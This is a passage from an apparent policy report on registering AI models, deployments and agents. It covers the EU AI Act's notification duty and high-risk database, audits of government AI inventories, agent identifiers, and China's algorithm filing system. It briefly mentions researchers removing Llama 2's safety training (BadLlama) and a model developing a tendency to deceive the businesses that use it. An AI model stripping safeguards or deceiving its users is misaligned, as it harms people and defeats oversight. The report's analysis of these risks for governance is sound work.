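They offered these figures as an example and set the general ones just above any model released before 2024. The table gives the main facts that a developer would then report, and whether a register of companies could hold them. (A legislature could attach a list of models to each company's entry, but every line of the list would then be a model record in all but name.)

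| Group | What the developer would report | Would a company entry do? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer identity | Legal name, registration number, address and contacts; the name and market status of each version | Mostly |
| Openness | The licence, and whether users can get the weights, data or code | No |
| Size | Total parameters, to within 10 per cent, and the average number active in use | No |
| Training compute | Operations used, including later training, to within 10 per cent | No |
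| Training data | Number of tokens, to within 5 per cent, and types of data | No |
| Architecture | General design, number and kinds of layers, any external memory | No |
| Hardware | Total computing capacity, and whether the model runs in a cloud service | Mostly |
| Security | Measures that protect the weights, data and code | Mostly |
| Evaluations | The tests that the developer ran, and their results | No |
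| Functions | What the model does, in a few plain sentences, and other major uses found | No |
| Monitoring | What the developer tracks after release, and what makes it act | Mostly |

Officials would use the company's details to reach it or sue it, much as they could with New York's register. The status of each version would show which models are on the market and which the developer has withdrawn, information that New York doesn't ask for. McKernon and colleagues also suggest optional items, including liability insurance and major customers. The customer list could help officials work out who was exposed to a newly discovered fault.

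Officials who know whether a model is open can tell whether its developer can still cut off access when a fault turns up, and whether other people can strip out its safeguards. In a project called BadLlama, researchers cheaply removed the safety training from Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published. Classifying a whole company as open or closed would often be misleading. Hadfield gives the example of Mistral, a French developer that published the weights of some models but not its most advanced ones.

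Size, compute and data are rough guides to what a model can do, and they are useful as long as direct tests of capability are poor. Officials could track them over time to forecast progress, and could check one figure against another. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. A model with 200 billion active parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens should therefore need about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, and if the developer reported a tenth of that, an official could ask why. A company-wide figure would be useless for this check because one developer's models can vary widely in size. The GPT-3 family alone ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters.

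These guides go out of date quickly. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given standard halves every eight or nine months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations in September 2024 would need less than 2 × 10^25 in September 2026, and the compute threshold would no longer cover it. The report accepts that officials would have to keep revising the thresholds.

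Developers would also tick the types of training data they had used, such as labelled images of people, recordings of voices, genetic sequences or data on toxic chemicals. An official worried about biological weapons could then search for every registered model trained on genetic data. Supporters disagree about whether developers should disclose where the data came from. McKernon and colleagues would leave this out at first because they expect developers to resist it strongly, whereas Hadfield's 2026 paper includes it.

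A description of the architecture helps officials interpret the numbers, since an efficient design can outperform a larger one. But it may be the least useful of the eleven groups, because officials without specialist training would struggle to check it and developers would have good commercial reasons to keep it vague.

Evaluation results are probably the most useful information in a model registry. They would include the developer's methods and scores, and the outcome of red-teaming, in which testers try to get round a model's safeguards. Where possible, officials could also see results on individual test items, which can reveal serious failures that don't show up in an average score. These results apply to a particular model, so a company's good score for one version is little evidence about the next.

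The description of a model's functions might help officials send an entry to the right agency, for example if the model's main purpose is to design proteins. But the developer of the model behind a chatbot could truthfully write that it generates text in response to prompts, and officials would learn almost nothing. This follows from the supporters' argument that nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model. Asking the developer for other uses it has discovered is an attempt to learn a little more.

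Hardware, security and monitoring are mostly company matters. The same chips may train and run many models, and their total capacity gives officials some idea of how large a model the company could build next. Officials could grade security on a common scale, such as the levels the research organisation RAND proposed for protecting weights. After an incident, they could compare what the company did with the procedures it had registered. A company entry would lose some detail, because a developer may guard its newest weights more closely than its old ones.

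Four of the eleven groups would fit reasonably well in a register of developers, and security and monitoring are close to the company practices that concern Ball and Ramakrishnan. The other seven vary from model to model.

### Secrecy and the public check

Only approved officials could read the entries in McKernon and colleagues' register. The public could search for a model, but would learn only whether its developer had registered it. That would be enough for business customers with a legal duty to check.

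Much of what a developer reports would be valuable to competitors. Some of it might also be dangerous, because test results can show an attacker what a model can do and how to defeat its safeguards. McKernon and colleagues also fear that news of a rival's progress would tempt developers to hurry and neglect safety. They add that companies would resist a confidential register less than a public one, and that a government could set it up sooner.

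The government would have to protect the confidential information it collects. McKernon and colleagues cite a 2015 breach at the US Office of Personnel Management that affected 22.1 million records. Part of their remedy is to collect less information, leaving out the location of data centres, for instance, because saboteurs could use it.

A confidential register fits poorly with one of the arguments for having it. Hadfield and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it was not democratically legitimate for company insiders alone to have full information about such a consequential technology. Their register would share that information with a few civil servants, but not with voters or independent scientists. Hadfield's later paper treats public transparency as a separate goal that other laws can pursue at the same time. This is a fair reply where such laws exist.

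Secrecy would also prevent outsiders from spotting mistakes in entries. Officials would depend on the developer's honesty, with penalties for false or incomplete answers. The 2023 proposal argues that this has an advantage, because law-abiding developers will register and the authorities can look more closely at those who don't. But officials can notice that a model is missing only if they have another way of knowing it exists.

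### Notification under the EU's AI Act

Hadfield and colleagues contrasted their plan with the EU's draft AI Act, which they said would have made developers enter details of models like those behind ChatGPT in a public database. For the most advanced models, the final law is closer to their proposal. Developers notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, which publishes a list.

The duty covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or which the Commission has judged equivalent. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider (roughly, a developer that places a model on the EU market) to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the first condition, or of learning that it will. Notification may therefore come before training ends.

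Comparing capabilities is difficult, so the law uses training compute as a stand-in. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes a model to be among the most advanced if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in New York's law. A provider can contest this when it notifies the Commission. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest supporting the argument with actual or forecast scores on standard tests. Promising good safeguards won't help, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that the model poses no risk. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides.

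The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. The provider can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but must give new reasons.

Under the guidelines, the standard for "most advanced" will change as models improve. A provider whose new model passes 10^25 operations but is well behind the leading models can reasonably argue for leaving it off the list. The EU's scheme thus keeps pace with the most advanced models, as Hadfield's would, but it sets the threshold according to risk rather than the limits of officials' knowledge.

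A notification contains far less than an entry in McKernon and colleagues' register. Under the guidelines, it should in particular give the amount of compute, to two significant figures, and explain how the provider estimated it. A provider that disputes the classification may tell the Commission more than one that accepts it, because the guidelines strongly advise providers disputing it to add any other facts that bear on capability, such as the model's architecture, number of parameters and training techniques.

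The provider keeps most of the remaining facts in its own files. It must maintain up-to-date documents on the model's architecture, training, data, computing and energy use, and give them to the AI Office, the Commission's AI unit, on request. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of this paperwork unless the model has systemic risk. Companies that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice also send the AI Office a safety framework and reports on their models. The EU therefore requires a short notice for every advanced model and can ask for the rest. Officials have less information to compare from day to day than a full register would give them, but a breach would also expose less.

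### Europe's records in late 2026

The duty to notify began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it, including with fines, a year later. Providers notify the Commission through EU SEND, a confidential platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission's records may lack some of these models until then.

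Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. New York's published list will name companies instead. It is hard to tell from outside how far the Commission has got with its list. Its page on Article 52 links to guidelines but not to a list, and its page for providers explains how to submit notifications but doesn't say how many it has received.

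Officials have also said little in public. On 11 September 2026 a journalist asked the Commission about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. A spokesman replied that it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. But the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on the German technology site heise. That answer would not have helped a business find out whether it was using an affected version.

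Other documents give only partial information. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin looked for these summaries in August 2026, and its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes a laborious search. OpenAI's summary was on a general help page, and the researchers found those of Google, Anthropic and Mistral more or less by accident. Among Chinese developers, they found a summary only from MiniMax.

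Once they had found a summary, they often couldn't tell which models it covered. Google had issued a single document for broad groups such as the "Gemma/Gemini Pro family", whereas Anthropic and Mistral had published separate summaries for models within a family, and these often differed in important ways. OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. AIAL was unsure whether this broke the law, because that depended on whether Sol counted as a separate model.

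On 29 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reported that one set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary nor joined informal talks with the Office. Another set, about safety and security, went to developers that the Commission did not name. AIAL's 20 missing summaries are hard to reconcile with the Office's 30 companies, because AIAL counted models and left out those with a 2027 deadline. A public register of models with a link to each summary would have saved AIAL most of its search. The list under Article 52 won't do this for every model, because it will include only those with systemic risk.

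### Danger in the whole system

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that several weak models may be dangerous together, which counts against any register that describes models one at a time. Even a single model can become more dangerous without any change to its weights. Suppose one of the 400 businesses that use the invented firm Alder's models gives its system access to a bank account and a tool for running code, and lets it work unattended for days. The system could now do more damage, but every figure in the model's entry is still correct. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each one, and training compute doesn't measure that.

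Supporters can reply that tools add to abilities the model already has. Officials can learn what those abilities are from an entry with good test results, and a developer can run its tests with tools attached. McKernon and colleagues would also have developers list in the entry any external memory or retrieval system and any major alternative uses they had found. EU law takes a similar approach. The European Commission says in its published answers to common questions that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when it considers whether to designate the model as a systemic risk.

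Supporters can also point out that many systems share a model. Alder has five versions on the market and 403 deployments. If one version has a dangerous flaw, officials can learn about it from one entry, before they know anything about the businesses that use it. Supporters also see a need for measures beyond a model register. Hadfield wants a separate register for AI agents, and McKernon and colleagues want governments to set extra safety requirements for AI in high-risk fields.

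This reply deals fairly well with tools the developer can foresee. It works less well for something a customer invents after registration, because the developer may never hear of it and couldn't then add it at the next half-yearly update. It fails for a system built from a hundred small models that each fall below every threshold, since the register would contain none of them. The Commission's power to designate smaller models doesn't solve this, because Article 52 refers to a model and not to a group of models working together. A much lower threshold would include the small models, but also thousands of harmless ones that McKernon and colleagues set their thresholds to exclude.

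## The case for registering deployments

A model register with thresholds high enough to leave out thousands of harmless models also leaves out small models that do serious harm. Between 2013 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model gave higher risk scores to people without Dutch citizenship. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded that they repay their benefits. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The model was only part of the cause, because the law was harsh and officials applied it harshly. But no register of frontier developers or frontier models would have included the tax authority or its model.

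An entry in a deployment register would have named the tax authority, explained the purpose of the scores and listed their inputs, including nationality. If the entry had been accurate, a parent, a journalist or a member of parliament could have challenged the practice years earlier.

### One model in different settings

Frazier and Reddie (2025) argue in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* that the setting in which people use an AI system is a better guide to its risks than the computing power used to train it. The same model may be fairly safe as a public health chatbot and much more dangerous as a military surveillance tool. They also give the example of a model trained mainly on English-language medical literature from North American hospitals, which may make mistakes with patients' records from rural clinics in sub-Saharan Africa. A model register would have the same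 entry for the model in both places.

Supporters of registering deployments compare an AI model to a car and its deployment to the way the car is driven. A Ford F-150 is much bigger and more powerful than a small Fiat, but an experienced driver taking an F-150 down a city street at 10 miles an hour is less dangerous than a teenager driving a Fiat at 90. Speed limits apply to both vehicles because the danger depends mostly on the driving.

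This comparison supports rules about use, but it is weak support for a register of uses. Governments limit how fast people drive, but they register cars rather than journeys. Frazier and Reddie don't propose a register. They would have developers disclose facts about their training data so that an industry body or a US government centre could rate which purposes a model suits, much as a ratings board labels video games. They would also keep compute thresholds as a reason to examine some models more closely.

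The case for registering deployments therefore also has to consider the people they affect. Someone whose bank refuses them a loan may not know that a model ranked their application, or which company supplied the model. As Hadfield notes, since 2018 EU data protection law has given people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. People can't use that right if they don't know that a computer was involved in the decision.

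The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use certain high-risk systems to tell people when a system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. A sentence in a bank's refusal letter will reach more applicants than a database that few of them will search. A register is more useful for people who never get a letter, such as a job-seeker who missed an advertisement because an algorithm didn't show it. It also helps researchers who want to compare hundreds of uses, and officials who have found a fault in one product and need to know who else is using it.

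### The EU database of high-risk systems

The EU has gone further than most governments in legislating for a register of this kind. The AI Act classes a system as high-risk partly by its purpose, regardless of its size. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) summarises the purposes listed in Annex III, which fall in areas such as recruitment, credit scoring, life and health insurance, education, law enforcement, migration and the courts. The Dutch benefits model would probably have qualified, because the list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is entitled to essential benefits.

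The European Commission's *Article 49* requires three different entries, and the European Commission's *Annex VIII* sets out the facts for each.

| What the entry describes | Who must file it | Main facts |
|---|---|---|
| A high-risk system | The provider | Provider's contact details; system's name, purpose, data and basic logic; whether it is on the market, withdrawn or recalled; countries; safety paperwork; instructions |
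| A system in a listed area that its provider considers not to be high-risk | The provider | Provider's contact details; system's name, purpose and market status; the exemption that the provider relies on |
| A public body's use of a high-risk system | The public body | Its contact details; a link to the provider's entry; summaries of its assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and, where the law requires one, on data protection |

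The provider must file an entry before putting the system on the market or into service, and must keep the entry up to date. A provider outside the EU can file through an authorised representative. The safety paperwork includes a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements. If an outside body has certified the system, the provider also adds a copy of the certificate and its expiry date.

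The two entries that providers file describe products, and only the public body's entry describes a deployment. A product entry gives more information about use than a model entry does, because it includes a purpose, but a single entry covers every customer who buys the product.

The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirm that private companies that only use a high-risk system don't have to register. Suppose a firm sells software for sorting job applications to 300 private employers and 12 public ones. The database would hold one entry for the software and 12 for its use. A rejected applicant could use the database to read about the software and to check whether a city council used it, but not to check whether one of the 300 companies did.

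The Act's preamble, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, allows private employers to register voluntarily, though it's hard to see why many would. The lack of a requirement is a serious omission in a register that supporters justify by the needs of affected people, because most hiring and nearly all lending happen in the private sector.

Annex VIII requires providers to register a system's purpose, data and operating logic, but not the general-purpose model they built it on. If Alder, the invented developer, found a dangerous fault in one of its models, officials could not rely on a database search to find the recruitment and credit systems that used it. EU providers notify the Commission separately about the most advanced models.

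### What the public can see

Most of the database will be open to everyone. *Article 71* of the EU AI Act requires the public part to be easy to navigate and machine-readable, so a researcher could download all the entries and compare them. The European Commission runs the database, but providers and public bodies enter the data. Entries must include the names and contact details of the people responsible for registration, so outsiders know whom to contact.

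Police, migration, asylum and border authorities are the main exception. The systems they use go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. In these entries, the provider leaves out the description of the system's data and logic, and the authority using the system leaves out its summaries of the effects on fundamental rights and data protection. Systems that act as safety components in critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, go on national registers instead.

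Some of this secrecy is justified, because a smuggler who knew which features a border system looked for might avoid them. But a summary of a rights assessment needn't reveal such details. An asylum seeker also has more to lose from a bad decision than most loan applicants do, yet will have to learn about the system from a notice, a lawyer or a court.

### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended these rules in July. The Commission had proposed ending registration for systems that fall in a listed area but that providers judge not to be high-risk. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the final law did not include this proposal.

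The Commission had put its case to national officials in December 2025, in slides included in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025). It argued that other safeguards would deter abuse. A provider would still have to document its reasons and show them to the authorities on request. The authorities could overrule the provider and impose fines, and anyone who suspected a breach could complain. It added that a provider with an exempt system would no longer risk punishment for failing to register it.

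These safeguards depend on somebody knowing that the system exists. Officials can't request the documents behind a system they don't know about, and members of the public are unlikely to complain about one. The final regulation keeps the entries because, according to its preamble, they are "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

It does shorten them. The original Act asked the provider for a short summary of its grounds for considering the system not to be high-risk, and for the countries in which it had made the system available. Both items have gone. The public will see which exemption a provider claims, for instance that the system performs only a narrow procedural task, but not why the provider thinks it applies. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment. (Article 49 continues to cite one of the deleted items in its rules for the restricted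 section, which looks like an oversight.)

The amendments also delayed the main duties for systems in the areas listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They set the date for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts at 2 August 2028. The database doesn't cover a system merely because it is part of such a product, however.

Providers are unlikely to have to register anything before December 2027, even though the regulation doesn't postpone the duty to register itself. The postponement applies to Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, and the duty is in Article 49, which is in Section 5. But according to the Commission's slides, no system counts as high-risk until the rules for classifying systems apply, and duties elsewhere in the Act have no practical effect before then. The slides use a different article as their example, but the reasoning applies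 equally to registration.

Even then the database will start with gaps. A high-risk system already on the market by that date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, and so are further copies of the same type and model. An unchanged recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore gain new customers for years without appearing in the database. Legal 500 notes that systems intended for public authorities are treated differently. Under the original Act, these must eventually comply even if nobody changes them.

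The European Commission has put a trial version online, called the *High-Risk AI Systems Database*. It is labelled "POC", presumably for "proof of concept", and the Commission promises "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU". The database cannot provide that view if it leaves out most private users. In August 2026 its *High-risk AI systems* page listed 23 systems, with columns for the provider, the information used, the area and the market status. Its *Deployments* page listed 22 uses, including a "Top AI Candidate Selection Manager" run by an organisation called "HRAIS DEPLOYER1". One of the 18 registered providers had a web address containing the words "test provider". These look like test entries, so the numbers don't show how many organisations will register.

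### How complete government registers have been

Several governments already list their own uses of AI, and auditors have checked some of the lists. The results are discouraging.

The Dutch government opened a public Algorithm Register in December 2022, partly in response to the benefits scandal. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit published *Focus on AI in Central Government*, based on a survey of 70 government organisations. The organisations reported 433 AI systems, some still experimental, and only 5 per cent were in the register. They had not assessed the risks of more than half of the 433 systems. Registration was not yet a legal duty, so these figures reflect a policy that relied mostly on encouragement.

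Britain's experience suggests that an instruction from central government may not be enough either. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which the government introduced in 2021, is a template in which public bodies describe a tool, its purpose, its data and the role of staff in its decisions. In February 2024 the government announced that central departments would have to use it. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee considered progress too slow, reporting in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that only 33 records had appeared by January 2025. The National Audit Office, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), had already found that 32 of the 87 bodies that answered its survey were using AI. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts records and the other counts organisations, many of which had more than one tool.

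American federal agencies have produced much longer lists. An executive order of December 2020 told most of them, but not the military or the intelligence agencies, to publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, examined the results in *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023). Twenty agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, but 15 of the 20 inventories had missing or inaccurate data. Some listed projects that the agencies later decided were not AI.

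The consolidated inventory that the US government released in December 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses of AI, of which agencies marked 227 as likely to affect people's rights or safety. The Government Accountability Office later found that uses at 11 agencies had nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. At that rate, an annual list can be badly out of date before the next one appears.

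The American record is still far from a reliable list, but it is much better than the Dutch or British one, probably because agencies had a yearly deadline and a fixed form, and because auditors publicly named those that fell short. All three governments were registering their own AI systems, so they could order their staff to answer. The Dutch auditors could measure the gap only because they could survey the organisations directly, and nobody has a comparable way to count the AI systems in a country's banks, shops and hospitals.

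Anyone can spot a missing company in a register of frontier developers, because there are only five to ten to list. A register of uses has thousands of entries, so a reader who doesn't find a system there can't tell whether it was left out or doesn't exist.

Supporters can reply that these registers imposed weak duties with few checks, and that stronger law would help. The EU's AI Act forbids a public authority to use a high-risk system if the authority finds that the provider has not registered it. That gives providers a commercial reason to register, since they can't sell an unregistered product to a government customer that checks. But the check covers only the provider's entry, and nobody outside the authority is well placed to notice if it has not registered its own use.

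### The burden on ordinary businesses

A law requiring private companies to register their uses of AI would affect far more companies than a law that applied to developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan make this objection to use-based regulation in general. Their main example is Texas's House Bill 1709, which legislators seriously considered until mid-March 2025. Legislators in at least a dozen states had proposed bills with the same basic framework.

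The bill would have applied to companies that develop, distribute or use AI, except small businesses. These companies would have had to write a risk management plan and an "algorithmic impact assessment" for any AI system making decisions that could materially affect a consumer's access to things like banking, health care or a job, or the terms of that access. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such paperwork might be sensible for a bank that uses AI to decide on loans. But the bill defined a decision so broadly that it also covered the many small choices leading up to the final one.

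Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a small business that advertises a vacancy on social media. The platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement, and so arguably makes a decision about access to employment. The business might then need to assess the algorithm, even though it didn't build it and can't inspect it. The same could be true if a manager asked a chatbot to help write the job description. The example is a little weak because, by their own account, the bill exempted companies that the federal Small Business Administration counts as small, but a firm just above that size would have had the problem.

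Besides the time spent on forms, registering deployments might lead some firms to avoid AI altogether. In others, senior managers might take control of every decision to use it, even though the economic benefits of a general-purpose technology tend to come from many people trying it out in their own work. Ball and Ramakrishnan take this last point from the researcher Jeffrey Ding. They also worry that rules written today would build in today's assumptions about how to run a business.

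Much of this burden would come from the assessments, and a registration duty could be far lighter. Entering the operator's name, the product and the purpose might take a few minutes, and it would require no technical knowledge if the operator could link to the provider's entry, as public bodies will in the EU. Supporters can also reply that only listed uses would need an entry. In the invented example of Alder, limiting the list to sensitive uses such as credit and hiring cut its business customers' entries from 400 to 40.

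A list helps only if people can tell what is on it, and the Texas example shows how hard that can be. Ball and Ramakrishnan's advertisement example is plausible, since EU law counts placing targeted job advertisements as a high-risk recruitment use. The EU handles such cases mainly by requiring the provider of the advertising system to register, rather than the employer who buys an advertisement. Exemptions for narrow or preparatory tasks free more systems from the heaviest duties, although their providers must still file the shorter entry.

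Ordinary businesses can nevertheless be required to register. Under the Act, a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system. An employer that bought a word-processing assistant and began using it to rank job applicants could take on a provider's duties, including registration. Supporters would say that the register ought to include such uses. But the employer may not know that the law now treats it as a provider, so the register could miss the uses that most need registering.

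Legislators have to choose the listed uses in advance, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think this will become harder as general-purpose models make new kinds of activity possible. A government could add a new use to the list after it caused harm, but that would be too late for the first victims. A longer initial list might cover such uses, but one that is too long would create the burden that made broad bills lose support.

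Ball and Ramakrishnan have another objection, which changing the list would not resolve. A model may develop a tendency to deceive people while its developer is training it. A business that later uses the model is unlikely to detect this and may be deceived itself. If someone else discovered the problem, a deployment register could show officials which businesses to warn, but those businesses' own entries would not reveal it beforehand.

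### Agents and the delivery of legal papers

Hadfield's proposal to register individual AI agents is meant to help courts more than regulators. To sue, a claimant has to identify the defendant, show that the court has authority over them and deliver the legal papers. A claimant can usually do the last two with a person's home address or a company's entry in the official register.

If an AI agent orders 5,000 umbrellas and never pays, the manufacturer may have no name or address for the buyer. Early products such as OpenAI's Operator avoided this problem. Hadfield notes that in mid-2025, an Operator user had to enter a name and card details before the agent could buy anything. But developers want agents that work for days without such interruptions, and buyers would then no longer have to give the seller a name at the time of purchase.

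A register could supply the name of the party liable for an AI agent's actions. A legislature might make the user strictly liable for everything the agent does, meaning liable even without fault, or it might choose the developer of the underlying model. The agent's entry would then have to give that party's address for legal papers.

Hadfield thinks letting people sue the agent itself could become attractive for the same reasons that led to company law. Tracing every transaction back to an individual is expensive, and it can seem unfair to hold one person responsible for actions nobody could have foreseen. The agent would then need its own money or insurance, since a judgment against an agent with neither would be worthless. Its registry entry would have to record its assets as well as its identity.

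Alan Chan and colleagues took a technical approach to the same problem in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). They proposed identifiers that would let other people and programs know they were dealing with an AI agent. An accompanying "agent card" could describe the underlying system, the particular running copy and the people or companies behind it. They also discussed real-time monitoring and logs of what agents do.

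A second paper by Chan and colleagues, *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), proposes attaching an identifier to each "instance" of a system, which may be as brief as a single conversation with a chatbot. They compare this to an identifier for a particular Boeing 747, which can also lead to information about other planes of the same type. Someone about to deal with the system could use the identifier to check its safety certificates. After an accident, an investigator could use it to find out whom to question, and a victim of a malfunction could learn whom to contact to have the system shut down. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most worthwhile for systems that can have large effects, for instance by moving money or contacting people.

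Put together, these proposals suggest an entry with roughly these facts:

- a unique identifier for the agent
- the person or business responsible for it, and an address for legal papers
- the system and model on which it runs, and their developers
- what the operator has authorised it to do, such as spending up to a certain amount
- any certificates or insurance, and a record of past incidents
- whether it is active, and whom to contact to stop it

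The responsible party and the address are enough for Hadfield's purpose. The other information would help a supplier decide whether to do business with the agent.

### Can anyone register an agent that lasts ten minutes?

A company normally exists for years and a car for a decade or more, but an agent may exist for only minutes, and it may start dozens of others to work on parts of its task. In the earlier example, Alder's 400 customers each kept 50 agents running, for a total of 20,000 entries. If every customer replaced its agents once a day, a register that listed each agent would gain 7.3 million entries a year from one developer's customers.

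A register that depended on a form and an official's approval would not work, because people could not check 7.3 million entries, and most would describe agents that had finished their work before anyone looked. Computers could handle that many, since internet companies already issue and cancel digital certificates on a much larger scale.

A more practical arrangement would be to register the operator once and let it issue identifiers automatically to its own agents. The public record would show which business used identifiers beginning with a given code. The business would keep the details of each agent and hand them over if a court or regulator asked. The umbrella manufacturer could then find the defendant from the identifier on the order, even if the agent had existed for only ten minutes. Similarly, a supplier can already sue a firm over an order without looking up the clerk who placed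 it.

A public entry for every personal agent could reveal that a particular person had been looking for a divorce lawyer or a cancer specialist. To protect users' privacy and keep the public record short, the service provider could hold the user's name and release it only for a good legal reason. The provider would need to check its users' identities, however, because otherwise the name it released could be false.

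Separate entries make more sense for long-lived agents. If the law allowed an agent to own property and sign contracts in its own name, creditors would need to know which assets belonged to which agent, and the agent would have to last long enough to pay them. A legislature could require individual registration for such agents and leave short-lived ones under their operator's entry.

So far the working systems are mostly private. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, announced in May 2025, gives an agent an identity in the directory of the company that uses it, much as a new employee gets an account. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, announced a month earlier, has agents publish a card listing their name, provider and skills so that other agents can find them. These tools help a company manage its own agents or connect them with other people's, but neither provides an official record of who will answer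 a lawsuit over an agent's actions.

Hadfield doubts that private schemes are enough. They can bind their own members and the parties to a transaction, but not a stranger whom an agent injures. If several schemes competed, a claimant might also have to search each one. Hadfield therefore wants a public register, which, according to the 2026 paper, legislatures have yet to create. The EU database won't be such a register when its duties take effect, because the provider of an agent that screens job applicants, for example, will register the product once, however many copies its customers run.

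An operator who doesn't want an identifier on an agent will leave it off. A fraudster, for example, could connect an open-weight model to a few tools and run it on a private computer. Banks, online shops and other businesses could refuse to deal with agents that lacked a valid identifier, which would keep honest operators in the system and make fraud harder. But these businesses would first need a way to recognise agents posing as human customers.

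## China's filing system for algorithms and AI services

AI apps for the public in China must display an official number from a government filing system, and Huawei's app store checks whether they have completed the filing. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, has run the system since March 2022. It started with recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in a feed, and in 2023 added synthetic media and then generative AI services. The CAC kept the older filings each time, so the system now has four kinds of entry.

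| Track | One entry stands for | Who files | When | What comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | An algorithm in a named service | The service provider | Within 10 working days after launch | The company's own assessment |
| Synthetic media | An algorithm in one commercial role | The service provider or the supplier of the technology | The same | The company's own assessment |
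| Generative AI services | A service and the model behind it | The company offering the service | Before launch | Official tests and two reviews |
| Applications that call a filed model | An application or feature | Its operator | Before launch | A lighter local review |

Chinese officials call the first three procedures filing (*beian*) and the last one registration (*dengji*).

### Recommendation algorithms

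The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued the first rules on 31 December 2021. The rules cover algorithms that personalise content, rank it, filter search results or make scheduling decisions, such as which courier gets which delivery. A company must file if its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilisation capabilities", which roughly means it could influence what large numbers of people think or do.

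The deadline falls after the launch, which suggests that officials originally had a simple registration in mind, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Bit Wise, the pseudonymous writer of that piece, interviewed Chinese lawyers about the system in 2024 for the newsletter ChinaTalk. The company first files its own details and, once officials accept those, files the algorithm and the products that use it, according to Guangzhou's official guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. Even at this stage, the CAC was collecting facts about a company, an algorithm and a product together.

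The public sees much less. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) examined the first 30 entries, which the CAC published in August 2022, including algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. Most were a single page with six short answers. The entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social network, contained only what anyone could have guessed. It said that the algorithm adds together the popularity of searches, discussion and sharing, and multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient".

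According to the filing website's manual for companies, which Sheehan and Du read, a company must name every dataset it used to train the algorithm, give the source of the data, and state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. It must also upload a security self-assessment, which the public can't read. The CAC does not appear to get the code. Officials may not have understood everything they received, since ByteDance employees reportedly used metaphors to explain their algorithms to the CAC. Sheehan and Du still think that even a list with little detail was useful, because it showed officials what they did not know and gave them a basis for asking for more.

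### Synthetic media

The rules on "deep synthesis", which took effect on 10 January 2023, extended the filing duty to algorithms that generate text, voices, music, images or virtual people. They apply to companies that offer such a service to users and to "technical supporters", which supply the technology to other businesses.

One model can therefore have two entries. Baidu filed ERNIE twice, once as the service provider for its consumer app and website and once as the technical supporter for its products for businesses. A model register would have one entry for ERNIE, while a deployment register would have one for each system built on it.

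Companies must display the filing number prominently and link to the public information, which describes the algorithm's basic principles, how it operates, and where and why the company uses it. The CAC publishes new entries in batches. The seventh, in August 2024, contained 487 algorithms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*.

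### Generative AI services

The measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, refer companies to the existing algorithm filing procedure. In practice, the CAC also set up a second, much harder procedure. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed described the original filing as largely a formality, whereas under the new procedure the authorities repeatedly tested the model.

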